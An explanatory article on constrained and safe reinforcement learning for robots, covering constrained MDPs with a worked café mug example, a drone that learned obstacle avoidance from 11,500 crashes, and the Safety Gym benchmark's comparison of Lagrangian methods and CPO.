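# Constrained and safe reinforcement learning: how robots learn physical danger

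## Constrained reinforcement learning and what a robot must learn about danger

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. The program, called the agent, tries an action, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. When the agent controls a robot, the actions it tries can harm the robot, its surroundings or people nearby, as *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) notes. Constrained reinforcement learning is the most common formal response to this risk. It measures harm separately from the task score and limits how much harm the agent may cause.

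A robot that carries mugs from a café's dishwasher to its counter can illustrate the basic terms of reinforcement learning. The robot's state at each moment is its position, its speed, and whether and how firmly it holds a mug. It picks an action, such as a command to its wheels, which changes the state partly by chance, since floors get wet and grips slip. The dynamics are the probabilities of each possible next state given the current state and action, and the robot usually starts without knowing them. After each step it receives a reward, a number its designers have defined to be high when the job goes well. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state, and is now usually a neural network. Learning means changing the policy to increase the expected total reward.

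A robot that always repeated the best action it knew would never find a better one, so it has to explore. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) describes exploration as taking actions that do not look ideal on current information but that teach the agent about its environment. Epsilon-greedy exploration, a crude method, picks an action at random a small fraction of the time. A random action in a video game can at worst lose the player a life, but random wheel commands to a robot holding a mug could cause physical damage.

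### The constrained Markov decision process

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) lets a designer specify how many broken mugs are acceptable. The designer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward for each broken mug, but would then have to decide how many deliveries one mug is worth. Most people find it easier to say how many breakages they will tolerate.

Eitan Altman's 1999 book is the standard treatment of the CMDP. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, which matter to someone running a communications network. Safety researchers use the same mathematics with harm in place of delay.

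In a CMDP every step produces two numbers. One is the reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. The other is the constraint cost c(s, a), which records harm or a broken safety rule. For a policy π, the expected totals are:

J_r(π) = E[ Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]

J_c(π) = E[ Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ]

The sum runs over time steps t. E stands for the average over everything that chance might do while the robot follows π, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. The word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. The problem is then:

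maximise J_r(π) over all policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

The budget d is the largest expected total constraint cost that a policy may incur. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) states the problem in this form and allows several costs, each with its own budget, so that broken mugs and bumped customers can have separate limits.

### A robot that carries mugs

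Suppose the café robot chooses on each trip between a fast and a slow way of carrying a mug. The fast way earns a reward of 10 and breaks 10% of the mugs. The slow way earns 6 and breaks 1%. The owner will accept an average of 4 breakages in 100 trips. The constraint cost is therefore 1 for a broken mug and 0 otherwise, and the limit d is 0.04.

The robot would exceed the breakage limit if it went fast every time. Going slow every time earns 6 per trip but uses only a quarter of the limit, so the robot does better by mixing the two speeds at random. If it goes fast with probability p, it breaks a fraction 0.10p + 0.01(1 − p) of the mugs. Setting this equal to the limit of 0.04 gives p = 1/3. The best policy therefore goes fast on one trip in three, on average, and earns an average of (1/3 × 10) + (2/3 × 6) = 7.33 per trip. A larger p would earn more but break the limit.

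The best policy in a CMDP often chooses some of its actions at random. Altman showed that a CMDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that needs no memory of the past, though it may need to randomise. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives an example with only two states in which randomised policies beat every deterministic one. It also notes that engineers find randomness hard to sell because it makes decisions hard to account for. For example, if a café owner asked why the robot hurried with one particular mug, the only explanation might be a random draw.

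In this example, going fast instead of slow gains 4 in reward and adds 0.09 breakages, so the reward gained per extra broken mug is 4 / 0.09, or about 44.4. This figure is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, usually written λ, which Kushwaha and colleagues interpret as the price of a violation. Loosening the constraint to allow one more breakage per hundred trips would raise the average reward by about 0.44 per trip.

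A fixed fine for each broken mug can't replace the budget, because no fine makes the robot prefer the particular mixture of fast and slow that the budget calls for. With a fine of 40, the fast way is worth 10 − 4 = 6 and the slow way 6 − 0.4 = 5.6, so the robot always goes fast and breaks 10% of the mugs. With a fine of 50, the values are 5 and 5.5, so it always goes slow. At about 44.4, both are worth 5.56, and the robot has no reason to prefer any mixture over any other. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* makes the general point that a policy can be optimal under the correct multiplier (here, the fine) and still fail to solve the constrained problem. Algorithms for CMDPs therefore keep adjusting the multiplier in response to violations.

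The calculations so far used known breakage rates. When a designer knows the full dynamics and the problem is small, linear programming finds the best policy without any trials that might break mugs. A robot that does not know the rates has to estimate them. Thirty trips by the fast way would break three mugs on average, but there is a 4% chance that the robot would see no breakage at all. If it estimated that the fast way breaks 5% of mugs when the true rate is 10%, it would calculate that it could go fast three times in four, and it would break 7.75% of mugs, nearly twice what the owner allowed.

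The budget also allows the optimal policy to break four mugs in a hundred indefinitely, because breaking fewer would earn less reward. This is sensible for mugs. If the constraint cost counted crushed fingers, the owner would want d = 0, and this CMDP would have no solution, because even the slow way fails 1% of the time. The robot would need a third way of carrying things, or would have to stay parked.

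### What sort of limit

Limiting an expected total is only one way to write a safety rule, and it suits some hazards poorly. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven formulations that researchers use. For a robot, the most important difference is whether the rule limits the average amount of harm, the chance that any harm occurs, or the harm at each step.

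Imagine two robots that each work a hundred shifts. One breaks a single mug in four of the shifts. The other breaks four mugs in one bad shift and none in the rest. Both average 0.04 mugs per shift, so a limit on the expected total treats them alike. A limit on the probability of a violation does not, because the chance that a shift contains any breakage is 4% for one robot and 1% for the other. Such a rule has the form:

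P(the robot enters an unsafe state at some point) ≤ δ

where δ is the accepted risk. It suits events that end the matter when they happen once, such as a walking robot's fall. Wachi and colleagues point to an inequality that connects it with the expected total. The probability of at least one violation can never exceed the expected number of violations, so a designer who keeps the expected count below δ has also kept the probability below δ. The price is some excess caution, since the count can be much larger than the probability when violations come in clusters. The inequality holds for a plain count, and discounting weakens it. With γ = 0.99, a fall at step 100 adds only about 0.37 to the discounted cost, and a robot could look safer on paper by falling late.

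Stricter still is a limit that must hold at every step:

c(s_t, a_t) ≤ w for every t

Here w is the most cost that any single step may incur. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot holding a glass, which it may release only when the glass stands on a stable surface. The rule applies at every step, so the robot may not drop the glass now even if it has behaved safely all day. Torque limits work the same way, because a single excessive command can ruin a motor. Rules of this kind are much harder for a learning system to satisfy than a budget. Kushwaha and colleagues report that many systems use an external safety filter, which checks each action the policy proposes and replaces the dangerous ones.

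Engineers therefore have to decide what a number like 4% refers to before they can say whether a robot is safe. They also have to decide when the limit applies, which is much harder.

### Safe at the end, or safe throughout

The CMDP as defined above constrains a policy but not the learning that produced it. If the café robot makes a thousand fast trips while it learns the breakage rates, it will smash about a hundred mugs, and its final policy may still satisfy J_c(π) ≤ 0.04.

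Zhao and colleagues formally distinguish safety after convergence from safety during training. Learning produces a sequence of policies π_1, π_2, ..., π_n. Safety after convergence requires only the final policy to stay within the limit, while safety during training requires every policy in the sequence to do so. Researchers call trying unfamiliar actions under this stricter requirement "safe exploration".

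Staying safe during training is hard because the agent needs to know which actions are dangerous before it has tried them. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) points out that an agent exploring at random has to visit an undesirable state before that state can be labeled undesirable. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) calls it a fundamental limitation that nobody can guarantee that an agent stays within hard limits at every step of training without prior knowledge of the dynamics. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) similarly concludes that safe exploration with a completely unknown model is "almost impossible".

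Amodei and colleagues warn that a robot helicopter that explores badly may hit the ground, and that other agents may destroy themselves or get stuck in states they cannot leave. Random exploration does nothing to avoid these outcomes. More sophisticated methods that follow one exploratory plan for a long time could be worse, since consistently following a bad plan can do more damage than a few random actions. Designers often program an override, such as a rule that makes the helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance.

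Even so, a little prior knowledge helps a lot. Amodei and colleagues ask whether someone who wants to learn about tigers should buy a tiger or a book about tigers. For a robot, an uncertain model can serve as the book. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* describes this model as a set of possible next states for each state and action, large enough to allow for what the designers don't know. The model is well-calibrated if the set always contains the true next state. The robot can then safely try any action for which every state in the set is safe, but this guarantee fails if the true next state falls outside the set.

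A robot that doesn't know the risk then performs worse instead of breaking more mugs. Suppose the café robot knows only that going fast breaks between 2% and 30% of them. To be sure of staying within budget, it must plan for 30%. It can then go fast about one time in ten and earn 6.41 per trip, compared with the 7.33 it could earn if it knew the true breakage rate.

Methods that aim to guarantee safety during training handle this problem in different ways. Zhao and colleagues describe some that define a set of policies known to be safe and return the learner to that set whenever it leaves, which requires extensive knowledge of the environment. Others start from one safe policy and expand the permitted set only as data confirm that the next step is safe. These methods need less knowledge at the start but explore more cautiously.

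Another option is to let the accidents happen in a simulator, a program that computes what would happen to a robot and its surroundings. A policy can crash there thousands of times without damaging a real robot. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) observes that methods which make only the final policy safe are adequate when an accurate simulator exists, but that many real systems lack one. The difference between simulated and physical behavior is called the sim-to-real gap. In the café, the simulator might get the friction of a wet handle wrong, and that friction can determine whether a mug falls. Amodei and colleagues expected that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary, because no simulator captures every complex situation.

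A robot can also learn from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person, or of a robot under a person's control, doing the task. A demonstration shows the robot one safe way to do the task, and the robot can then limit its own experiments to small variations on it. However, demonstrations by careful people contain very few accidents, such as dropped mugs, for the robot to learn from.

### Harmful outcomes and the actions that lead to them

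So far we have taken the constraint cost as given, but someone had to decide that a broken mug counts 1 and a spilled coffee counts 0. To avoid danger, a robot must know which outcomes are harmful and which actions lead to them. A CMDP represents the first in the cost function c and the second in the dynamics.

To avoid a danger, a robot needs both to predict it and to have a cost attached to it, and it can have one without the other. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) repeats an example from Amodei and colleagues, in which a cleaning robot trying out quicker ways to mop must not push its mop into an electrical outlet. One such robot might have a large cost attached to short circuits but be unable to predict that a wet mop will cause one. Another might predict the short circuit accurately but have no cost attached to it. More data on mops and outlets would help the first robot.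 The second could practise forever without learning to avoid short circuits, because nothing in the physics of a short circuit marks it as bad. The general statement of the control problem in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) allows for both kinds of ignorance, since the model of the system and the constraints on it may each be partly or entirely unknown.

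Most work on CMDPs assumes that designers supply the cost function and leaves the robot to learn the rest. The definitions of safety that Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collect show how much this leaves to people. In one, humans label states as safe or unsafe, and an agent is safe if it never reaches an unsafe one. Another tries to do without labels. It counts an agent as safe if it can get back to each state it visits from any other, so that its errors are reversible. This catches the broken mug. It also condemns a robot that drills a hole exactly where the carpenter asked for one, and it has no complaint about a robot that bumps a customer hard and then rolls back to where it was, unless the state includes the customer's bruise. Someone has to decide that the bruise belongs in the state. I

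n practice it is nearly always a designer.

Researchers have tried very different ways of giving robots both pieces of knowledge. They have let machines crash, counted violations in simulators, posted people to intervene, staged failures deliberately and measured injuries. Four questions make such cases comparable:

1. Who decided what counts as harm?
2. How did the robot learn what leads to it?
3. How much harm did that learning cost?
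4. How far did the knowledge reach beyond the conditions of training?

The questions also help define grounded knowledge of danger. Philosophers have more demanding accounts, but as a working definition, knowledge is grounded if it comes from a record of what a physical action did to whatever acted or to the things around it, and if that record now changes what the robot does. A speed limit derived from a hundred measured collisions is grounded in this sense, even if the robot that obeys it has never touched anything, while the same limit set by an engineer's intuition is not, however well it works.

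The café robot with its table of breakage rates does poorly on this test. The owner decided that broken mugs were the harm. The robot learned nothing about what breaks them, because the rates were given as part of the problem. It broke no mugs while learning, though whoever measured the rates must have broken some. The rates of 10% and 1% also have limited reach, since they hold only for those mugs on that floor. A delivery of thinner mugs would put the robot over budget, but the numbers in its calculation would stay the same.

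## A drone that crashed 11,500 times to learn what to avoid

Unlike the café robot, which used breakage rates that someone else had measured, a drone at Carnegie Mellon University collected its own data by crashing. In *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) describe how they crashed it 11,500 times and used the recordings to teach it to fly indoors without hitting anything.

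The method is self-supervised learning, in which the training labels come from the robot's own measurements instead of from people. It isn't constrained reinforcement learning, because the drone had no reward to maximise and no constraint-cost budget to stay within. A network learned to sort pictures into two classes, and the researchers wrote the rule that turned its output into flight. The experiment is still the clearest baseline for judging more careful methods, because the harm was real and the labels for it came from the drone's own sensor.

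### Collecting the crashes

The drone was a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a hobby quadcopter with a camera, an accelerometer and a protective hull. The researchers placed it in a room, where it took off, picked a random direction and flew straight until it hit something. Then it returned to its starting point, using software that tracks position from camera images, and picked another direction. It repeated this until a crash left it unable to recover. Over 40 hours of flying in 20 indoor environments, it crashed about once every 12.5 seconds.

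Gandhi and colleagues collected crashes by flying the drone in random straight lines. They decided against steering it into objects by hand because a person's intuition about what to hit would have biased the data. Ordinary navigation software would have crashed too rarely, and only in the ways such software tends to fail. Once the drone had learned a first policy from the random flights, the researchers flew it with that policy and collected the crashes that still happened, which gave them harder examples.

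The researchers used an accelerometer to identify the moment of each impact and cut the recording there. They labelled images from the first stretch of every flight, far from the obstacle, as safe for flying forward, and images from the last stretch, just before the impact, as unsafe. They threw away the images in between. They chose the lengths of the two stretches by rule of thumb, so it was their judgment, not the sensor, that determined how close to a crash was too close. They also chose to count every impact as equally harmful, and an accelerometer can't distinguish hitting a wall from hitting a person.

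The researchers then trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network that had already learned from many ordinary photographs, to predict the label from a single camera image.

### Steering with a yes-or-no classifier

The trained network could predict only whether flying straight ahead was safe. To steer the drone, Gandhi and colleagues ran the network on each full camera image and on separate crops of its left and right sides. If the network predicts that flying straight into the left crop would be safe, then turning left is probably a good idea.

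The three probabilities are P(S) for straight, P(L) for left and P(R) for right. While P(S) stays above a threshold, the drone flies forward at constant speed and turns at a rate proportional to P(R) − P(L), so it drifts towards the clearer side. If P(S) falls below the threshold, the drone stops and rotates towards the side with the higher probability until the view ahead looks safe again. If P(R) is 0.8 and P(L) is 0.3, for example, the drone veers right when the way ahead is clear and rotates right on the spot when it isn't. The rule uses no map or memory of earlier images.

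### How far it flew

The researchers compared the drone with three alternatives. One flew in the best available straight line. Another steered using depth that a network estimated from a single image. The third was a person with a joystick, who saw only the drone's camera image and had a practice flight first. Each flew five times in each of six environments. The table gives the average distance in metres before a run ended, either because the drone collided with something or because it began spinning in small loops.

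| Environment | In training data? | Straight line | Depth prediction | Crash-trained | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass door | No | 3.3 | 3.1 | 27.9 | 84.0 |
| Office floor | Yes | 6.2 | 14.0 | 54.0 | 99.9 |
| Building entrance | Yes | 2.7 | 13.4 | 42.3 | 119.6 |
| Hallway | No | 6.2 | 24.9 | 115.2 | 95.7 |
| Hallway with chairs | No | 2.7 | 25.5 | 86.9 | 69.3 |
| Wean Hall | No | 4.2 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 70.6 |

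The crash-trained drone outperformed depth prediction in every test environment and beat the human pilots in the two hallways. But in Wean Hall, where short corridors meet at right angles, it flew less than a third as far as the pilots did.

At the glass door, depth prediction did slightly worse than flying blindly in a straight line, because glass makes the nearest obstacle look further away than it is. The crash-trained drone flew nine times as far, though human pilots flew three times as far as it did. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that the drone had learned visual signs of glass from hitting windows during training. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by retraining the network without the window crashes.

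Two of the six test environments had also appeared in training, but there is little sign that this inflated the results. The drone reached 54% and 35% of the human distance in the familiar environments, and between 32% and 125% in the new ones. Small differences in the table mean little, given five flights each and no measure of spread.

A more serious gap is that the experiment included no alternative that learned from similar images without real crashes. It shows that the whole system works better than depth prediction, but not that the crashes had to be real, or that crashes were needed at all. Gandhi and colleagues relied on two arguments for those claims.

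### Whether people supply enough crashes

They argue first that people never fly into avoidable obstacles, so a drone can't learn what to avoid by imitating them.

Footage of crashes by human drone pilots does exist, but it is scarce and slow to label. For *FPV-CRASH*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 526 clips of drone crashes, filmed from on board, from about 40 YouTube compilations. People presumably flew most of these drones, but 526 crashes is far fewer than 11,500. Somebody also had to replay each clip frame by frame to find the moment of impact, a job the accelerometer did automatically in the 11,500-crash experiment. When a second annotator repeated the work on 53 clips, the two agreed to within half a second on 85.7% of them. The scarcity of footage and the work of labeling it are also why some researchers have people stage failures for robots to learn from.

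Later work suggests that such examples help. *DevGRU* (2026) first trained a navigation policy only on collision-free data. It then reproduced the collisions that this policy caused, corrected the target movements, and added about 10,000 of the resulting samples to the training set. A second policy, trained on the expanded set, was more robust. This method closely resembles the second stage of the Carnegie Mellon data collection, except that the robot learned from the new samples where it should have gone as well as where it shouldn't.

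Adding crashes to a robot's successful training examples may not be enough. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a ground robot that learned from both successes and collisions, which the researchers kept separate in training. They attribute its improvement to this separation, not merely to the collision data. They gathered the collisions in a simulator, so their result supports training on simulated crashes but is not evidence for using real ones.

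Crashes can also teach a robot how far away obstacles are. Raistrick, Kulkarni and Fouhey (2021), in *Collision Replay*, let a simulated agent wander through scanned buildings at random. After each collision, they labelled the previous position as one step from a collision, the position before it as two steps, and so on. A single label is a poor guide to distance because a wandering agent takes detours. In their example, an agent that starts 20 steps from a wall and moves towards it 80% of the time takes 33 steps on average to reach it. Their network therefore learned the distribution of times to collision for each direction. The shortest plausible time gives the distance to the nearest obstacle, which the Carnegie Mellon network did not estimate.

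### Whether simulators can replace the crashes

The second argument is that simulators misrepresent cluttered rooms. It was directed at *CAD2RL* (Sadeghi and Levine, 2016), which trained a drone entirely in simulated hallways with randomly chosen textures, lighting and furniture. The rendering was far from realistic, but Sadeghi and Levine hoped that with enough variety, the real world would look to the drone like one more variation.

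In real corridors, Sadeghi and Levine's drone flew an average of 27.3 metres between collisions in one building and 13.7 metres in another, which was narrower and had glossy walls. Gandhi and colleagues objected that most of these tests took place in empty corridors, where a drone can steer using only the converging lines of the walls. The objection was fair for the flights that Sadeghi and Levine measured. They also demonstrated the drone flying through a small maze of chairs and boards, but gave no success rate. In another demonstration, it crashed into a reflective glass door because it had met nothing like one in training.

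In *Generalization through Simulation*, Kang, Belkhale and colleagues (2019) compared simulated and real training data on a 27-gram drone in a hallway it had not seen before. Trained only in simulation, the drone flew for a median of 16.5 seconds before colliding. Trained only on real data, it flew for 7.8 seconds. When the researchers kept the visual part of the simulation-trained network and used real flights to learn which actions lead to collisions, it flew for 85.8 seconds, essentially the whole hallway. The real data came from one hour in a single hallway, a fortieth of the flying time at Carnegie Mellon, so the poor result for real data alone is weak evidence of what a drone can learn from 11,500 varied crashes. The combined system also hit a glass door. Its real data contained no glass doors, and in the simulator the drone could fly through many of them.

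Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues later avoided much of the visual problem in *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) by giving their network depth images computed from two cameras, which look much the same in simulation as in reality. The network learned without real crashes, in simulated courses of schematic trees and simple shapes, by imitating a planner that knew where every obstacle was. In cluttered real forests and snowy mountains, the drone never crashed at average speeds of 3 and 5 metres per second. It completed 8 of 10 flights at 7 metres per second and 60% at 10 metres per second.

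*LiDAR-based drone navigation with reinforcement learning* (2023) reports worse results. Its simulation-trained drone, which carried a laser range sensor, avoided hitting a tree in only 13 of 25 real forest flights. The simulated trees were crude, but so were those of Loquercio and colleagues. The drone was also heavy for its motors, which probably contributed to the collisions.

Simulation has since improved even for drones that steer by ordinary colour images, the hardest case in 2017 for those who, unlike Gandhi and colleagues, favoured simulation. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Flying in Clutter on Monocular RGB by Learning in 3D Radiance Fields*, built photorealistic copies of real scenes from video and trained a policy inside them. They also used a few minutes of footage from the drone's type of camera to make the network ignore differences between rendered and real images. The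 policy succeeded in nine of ten simulated flights and eight of ten real ones. Randomising the appearance of the scenes, as Sadeghi and Levine had done, was not enough alone. *Neural-Primitive* (2026) reported that a planner trained only on simulated data guided a drone through gaps under 0.8 metres wide. *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reported success in all ten real flights at every speed tested in its two easier environments.

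The second argument no longer holds as a general claim, because simulation-trained drones now fly through real clutter, mostly without hitting it. A narrower point still holds, which is that a simulator contains only the hazards somebody put into it, while a drone that crashes in real rooms will also hit those nobody thought of. The remaining failures of simulation-trained drones tend to come from what people left out. Huang and colleagues' real crashes happened mainly because air from the propellers made foliage sway, which their simulator didn't model. *Learning Event-based Obstacle Avoidance via Differentiable Simulation* (2026) describes reliable real flights but warns that its simulated obstacles have no surface texture.

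Glass remains the best example. Depth images solved much of the visual problem, but transparent surfaces can make conventional depth sensors fail, as Hopkins, Murali and colleagues explain in *Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots* (2025). Their system looks for reflections instead. The drone in *Active Contact Engagement for Aerial Navigation in Unknown Environments with Glass* (2025) identifies surfaces that might be glass and can plan deliberate contact with them. One planned touch can confirm an obstacle that the Carnegie Mellon drone had to learn to avoid through many collisions.

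### What a crash cost

Gandhi and colleagues write that because the hulls are cheap and easy to replace, "the cost of catastrophic failure is negligible." Sadeghi and Levine, however, had chosen simulation because a single collision can damage or destroy a drone.

In *BADGR*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) trained a wheeled robot on 42 hours of mostly random driving. One of their stated assumptions is that it is acceptable for the robot to experience undesirable events, including collisions. Off road, the robot's motion sensors detected a collision when an obstacle stopped it. From this experience it learned that it could drive through some tall grass, whereas a robot steering by laser range measurements mistook the grass for an obstacle and did not move.

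But the robot weighed 17 kilograms, and Kahn and colleagues didn't want it to damage property in urban areas, so there they counted a collision whenever the laser sensor measured an obstacle close by. Raistrick and colleagues suggest doing the same wherever real collisions are unsafe, with a threshold of perhaps 10 centimetres. This protects property, but the robot learns to avoid being near things even when hitting them would do no harm.

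The drone could learn from real crashes because each one cost almost nothing. At $50 each, 11,500 crashes would have cost $575,000.

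## Safety Gym: learning to keep within a budget of violations

The Carnegie Mellon drone had no limit on how often it could crash. In 2019 OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to earn reward while keeping its violations within a budget. The release post, *Safety Gym* (2019), illustrated the long-term aim with a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience any.

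In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard approach to safe exploration and used Safety Gym to compare existing algorithms. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) described Safety Gym as one of the most popular public benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning.

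### Robots, tasks and hazards

Safety Gym runs in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and comes with three robots. Point slides around a flat plane, with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two independently driven wheels. Doggo has four legs with three controls each. Every robot has three tasks: reaching a series of goal positions, pressing a series of buttons, and pushing a box to a series of goals.

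The robots must avoid five kinds of things: hazardous circles on the floor, small blocks that stand for fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects called gremlins, and the wrong buttons. Each combination of robot and task has an easier and a harder version, which makes 18 environments. The simulator rearranges the objects at the start of every episode so that a robot can't succeed by memorising a route.

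The constraint cost is 1 for any step in which the robot does something unsafe, and 0 otherwise. Ray and colleagues wrote this rule by hand, and it depends little on the simulated physics. Driving through one of the circles, for example, has no physical effect. Hitting the vase adds no cost in the easier goal task but adds 1 in the harder version. The robot doesn't have to work out what the objects are, because each of its simulated range sensors detects only one kind.

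An episode lasts 1,000 steps and the budget d is 25, so a policy may be unsafe for an average of 2.5% of its steps. Ray and colleagues trained Point and Car for 10 million steps (10,000 episodes) and Doggo for 100 million steps.

### Putting a price on violations

In the café example, the known breakage rates gave a price of about 44.4 per broken mug. A robot in Safety Gym doesn't know its rates, so a Lagrangian method searches for the price while the robot learns:

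1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the reward and the cost.
2. Calculate J_c, the average cost per episode.
3. Change the policy to increase reward minus price × cost.
4. Set the new price to max(0, price + step size × (J_c − d)).
5. Repeat with the changed policy.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can handle the third step. As Wachi and colleagues point out, the expected cost has the same mathematical form as the expected reward, so the two can be combined into a single score to maximise.

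Suppose the penalty per unsafe step starts at 0 and is updated with a step size of 0.01. If the first batch averages 60 unsafe steps per episode against a budget of 25, the penalty rises by 0.01 × (60 − 25) = 0.35. A shortcut across a hazard that takes four unsafe steps and gains 2 points of reward now loses 1.4 in penalties, so it is still worth taking. A second batch at 60 raises the penalty to 0.70. The shortcut then loses 2.8, so the robot does better to go round. If later batches average 15 unsafe steps, the penalty drops by 0.10 per batch. After three batches it is 0.40, and the shortcut is worth taking again. Lagrangian methods are prone to this kind of oscillation.

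Fixing the penalty in advance avoids the oscillation, but the right value is hard to find. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged "ant" for running in a wide circle but required it to stay inside a safe area narrower than the circle. With a fixed penalty of 1, the ant earned its reward but committed a very large number of violations. With a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

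The adjustable penalty's weakness is that it rises only after the robot has exceeded its budget. A batch for Point, the simplest robot, contains 30 episodes, so at 60 unsafe steps per episode, it takes 1,800 unsafe steps before the penalty first changes. When Achiam and colleagues started the penalty at 1,000 instead of 0, Point stayed within its budget, but its reward could fall substantially.

A penalty that works early in training can also prove too low later. In the same study, an ant trained with an adjustable penalty stayed roughly within its limit for about 350 rounds of training because it could not yet run. When it learned to run, its violations rose faster than the penalty could adjust. The low penalty had been right for a slow ant but gave no indication of how a fast one would behave.

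Ray and colleagues accept that standard methods that learn no model of their environment and keep no store of past experience "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them."

### Predicting the cost of the next policy

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced, tries to stop the robot from exceeding its budget in the first place. Before each change to the policy, CPO uses data from the old policy π_k to predict what the new policy π would cost. It then picks the change that promises the most reward among those that satisfy two conditions:

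J_c(π_k) + E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

D(π, π_k) ≤ δ

Here A_c(s, a) is the expected extra cost of taking action a in state s instead of following the old policy. D measures how much the two policies differ, and δ is the largest difference allowed, since data from the old policy are a poor guide to a very different one. CPO also puts a penalty weight on cost, but it recalculates the weight from scratch at every update instead of adjusting the previous value up or down.

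Achiam and colleagues proved that if the algorithm solves this problem exactly, the new policy satisfies

J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the most that one step under the new policy would change the expected cost in any state. The second term is the amount by which the policy might exceed its budget, and it can be very large. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, for example, it is about 1,400ε. If ε is only 0.1, the bound allows the discounted cost to exceed the budget by 140. But a cost of at most 1 per step can never add up to more than 100 at this discount, so the bound rules out nothing.

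The working algorithm departs further from the theory because it estimates its quantities from a limited sample and approximates the curved relationship between policy and cost with a straight line. These errors can push a policy over budget, and CPO may then have to ignore the reward and make an update that only reduces cost. CPO also depends on past violations, because its predictions come from the old policy's experience. If that policy never went near a gremlin, its data contain no evidence that gremlins are costly.

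In the 2017 experiments, CPO kept costs close to the limit more consistently than the adjustable penalty did, but in Safety Gym it was the less consistent of the two.

### What each algorithm achieved

Ray and colleagues tested CPO against two standard algorithms that ignore cost, PPO and TRPO, and against a Lagrangian version of each. The table shows averages over the 18 environments, with three training runs in each, scaled so that PPO scores 1.

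| Algorithm | Reward | Final cost above budget | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The Lagrangian methods eliminated about 98% of the excess cost but gave up two-thirds or more of the reward. CPO kept most of the reward but eliminated less than half of the excess cost. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's remaining excess cost to approximation errors and suggest that their environments are harder than those used in 2017. They also left out the original CPO's learned predictor of failures, which adds a safety margin. This omission probably explains only part of the difference from the 2017 results, since Achiam and colleagues had found that CPO came close to its limit even without the predictor.

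A robot can have a low cost without having learned to avoid hazards. With PPO-Lagrangian, Doggo kept within budget, or nearly so, by achieving nothing. Its average reward was 0.0 on the same scale, although plain PPO had taught it to walk and do its tasks. Point, trained with TRPO-Lagrangian, got 0.565 of PPO's reward with only 1.4% of the excess cost, so it must have been reaching its goals while mostly avoiding the hazards.

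### Counting the cost of training

The last column of the table gives the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. The budget is 25 per 1,000-step episode, so a robot that stays within it on average during training has a cost rate of at most 0.025.

Suppose two robots each train for 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps and end with the same policy, which takes 25 unsafe steps per episode. One took 25 per episode throughout training, while the other took 100 per episode for the first half and 25 for the second. Their final policies get the same score, but the robots took 250,000 and 625,000 unsafe steps during training. Their cost rates, the fraction of training steps that were unsafe, are therefore 0.025 and 0.0625. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many later comparisons looked only at the final policy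 and so could not have distinguished the two.

Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has flaws. A long run can dilute a bad start. If the second robot trained for another 90,000 episodes at 25 unsafe steps each, its cost rate would fall to about 0.029, even though its total number of unsafe steps would rise to 2.9 million. A run that alternates between very safe and very dangerous behavior can also have the same rate as a steady one.

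The scaled cost rates in the table are also easy to misread, because a rate about a quarter of PPO's may be no more than the budget allows. If PPO took 100 unsafe steps per episode, a robot that took exactly the 25 allowed in every episode would score 0.25.

A robot that stays within its budget can still commit many violations. Point could take 250,000 unsafe steps during training without exceeding its budget, and Doggo could take 2.5 million. These totals can't be compared directly with the drone's 11,500 crashes, because a robot that sits in a hazardous circle for 25 steps adds 25 to its count and damages nothing.

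### Safety-Gymnasium

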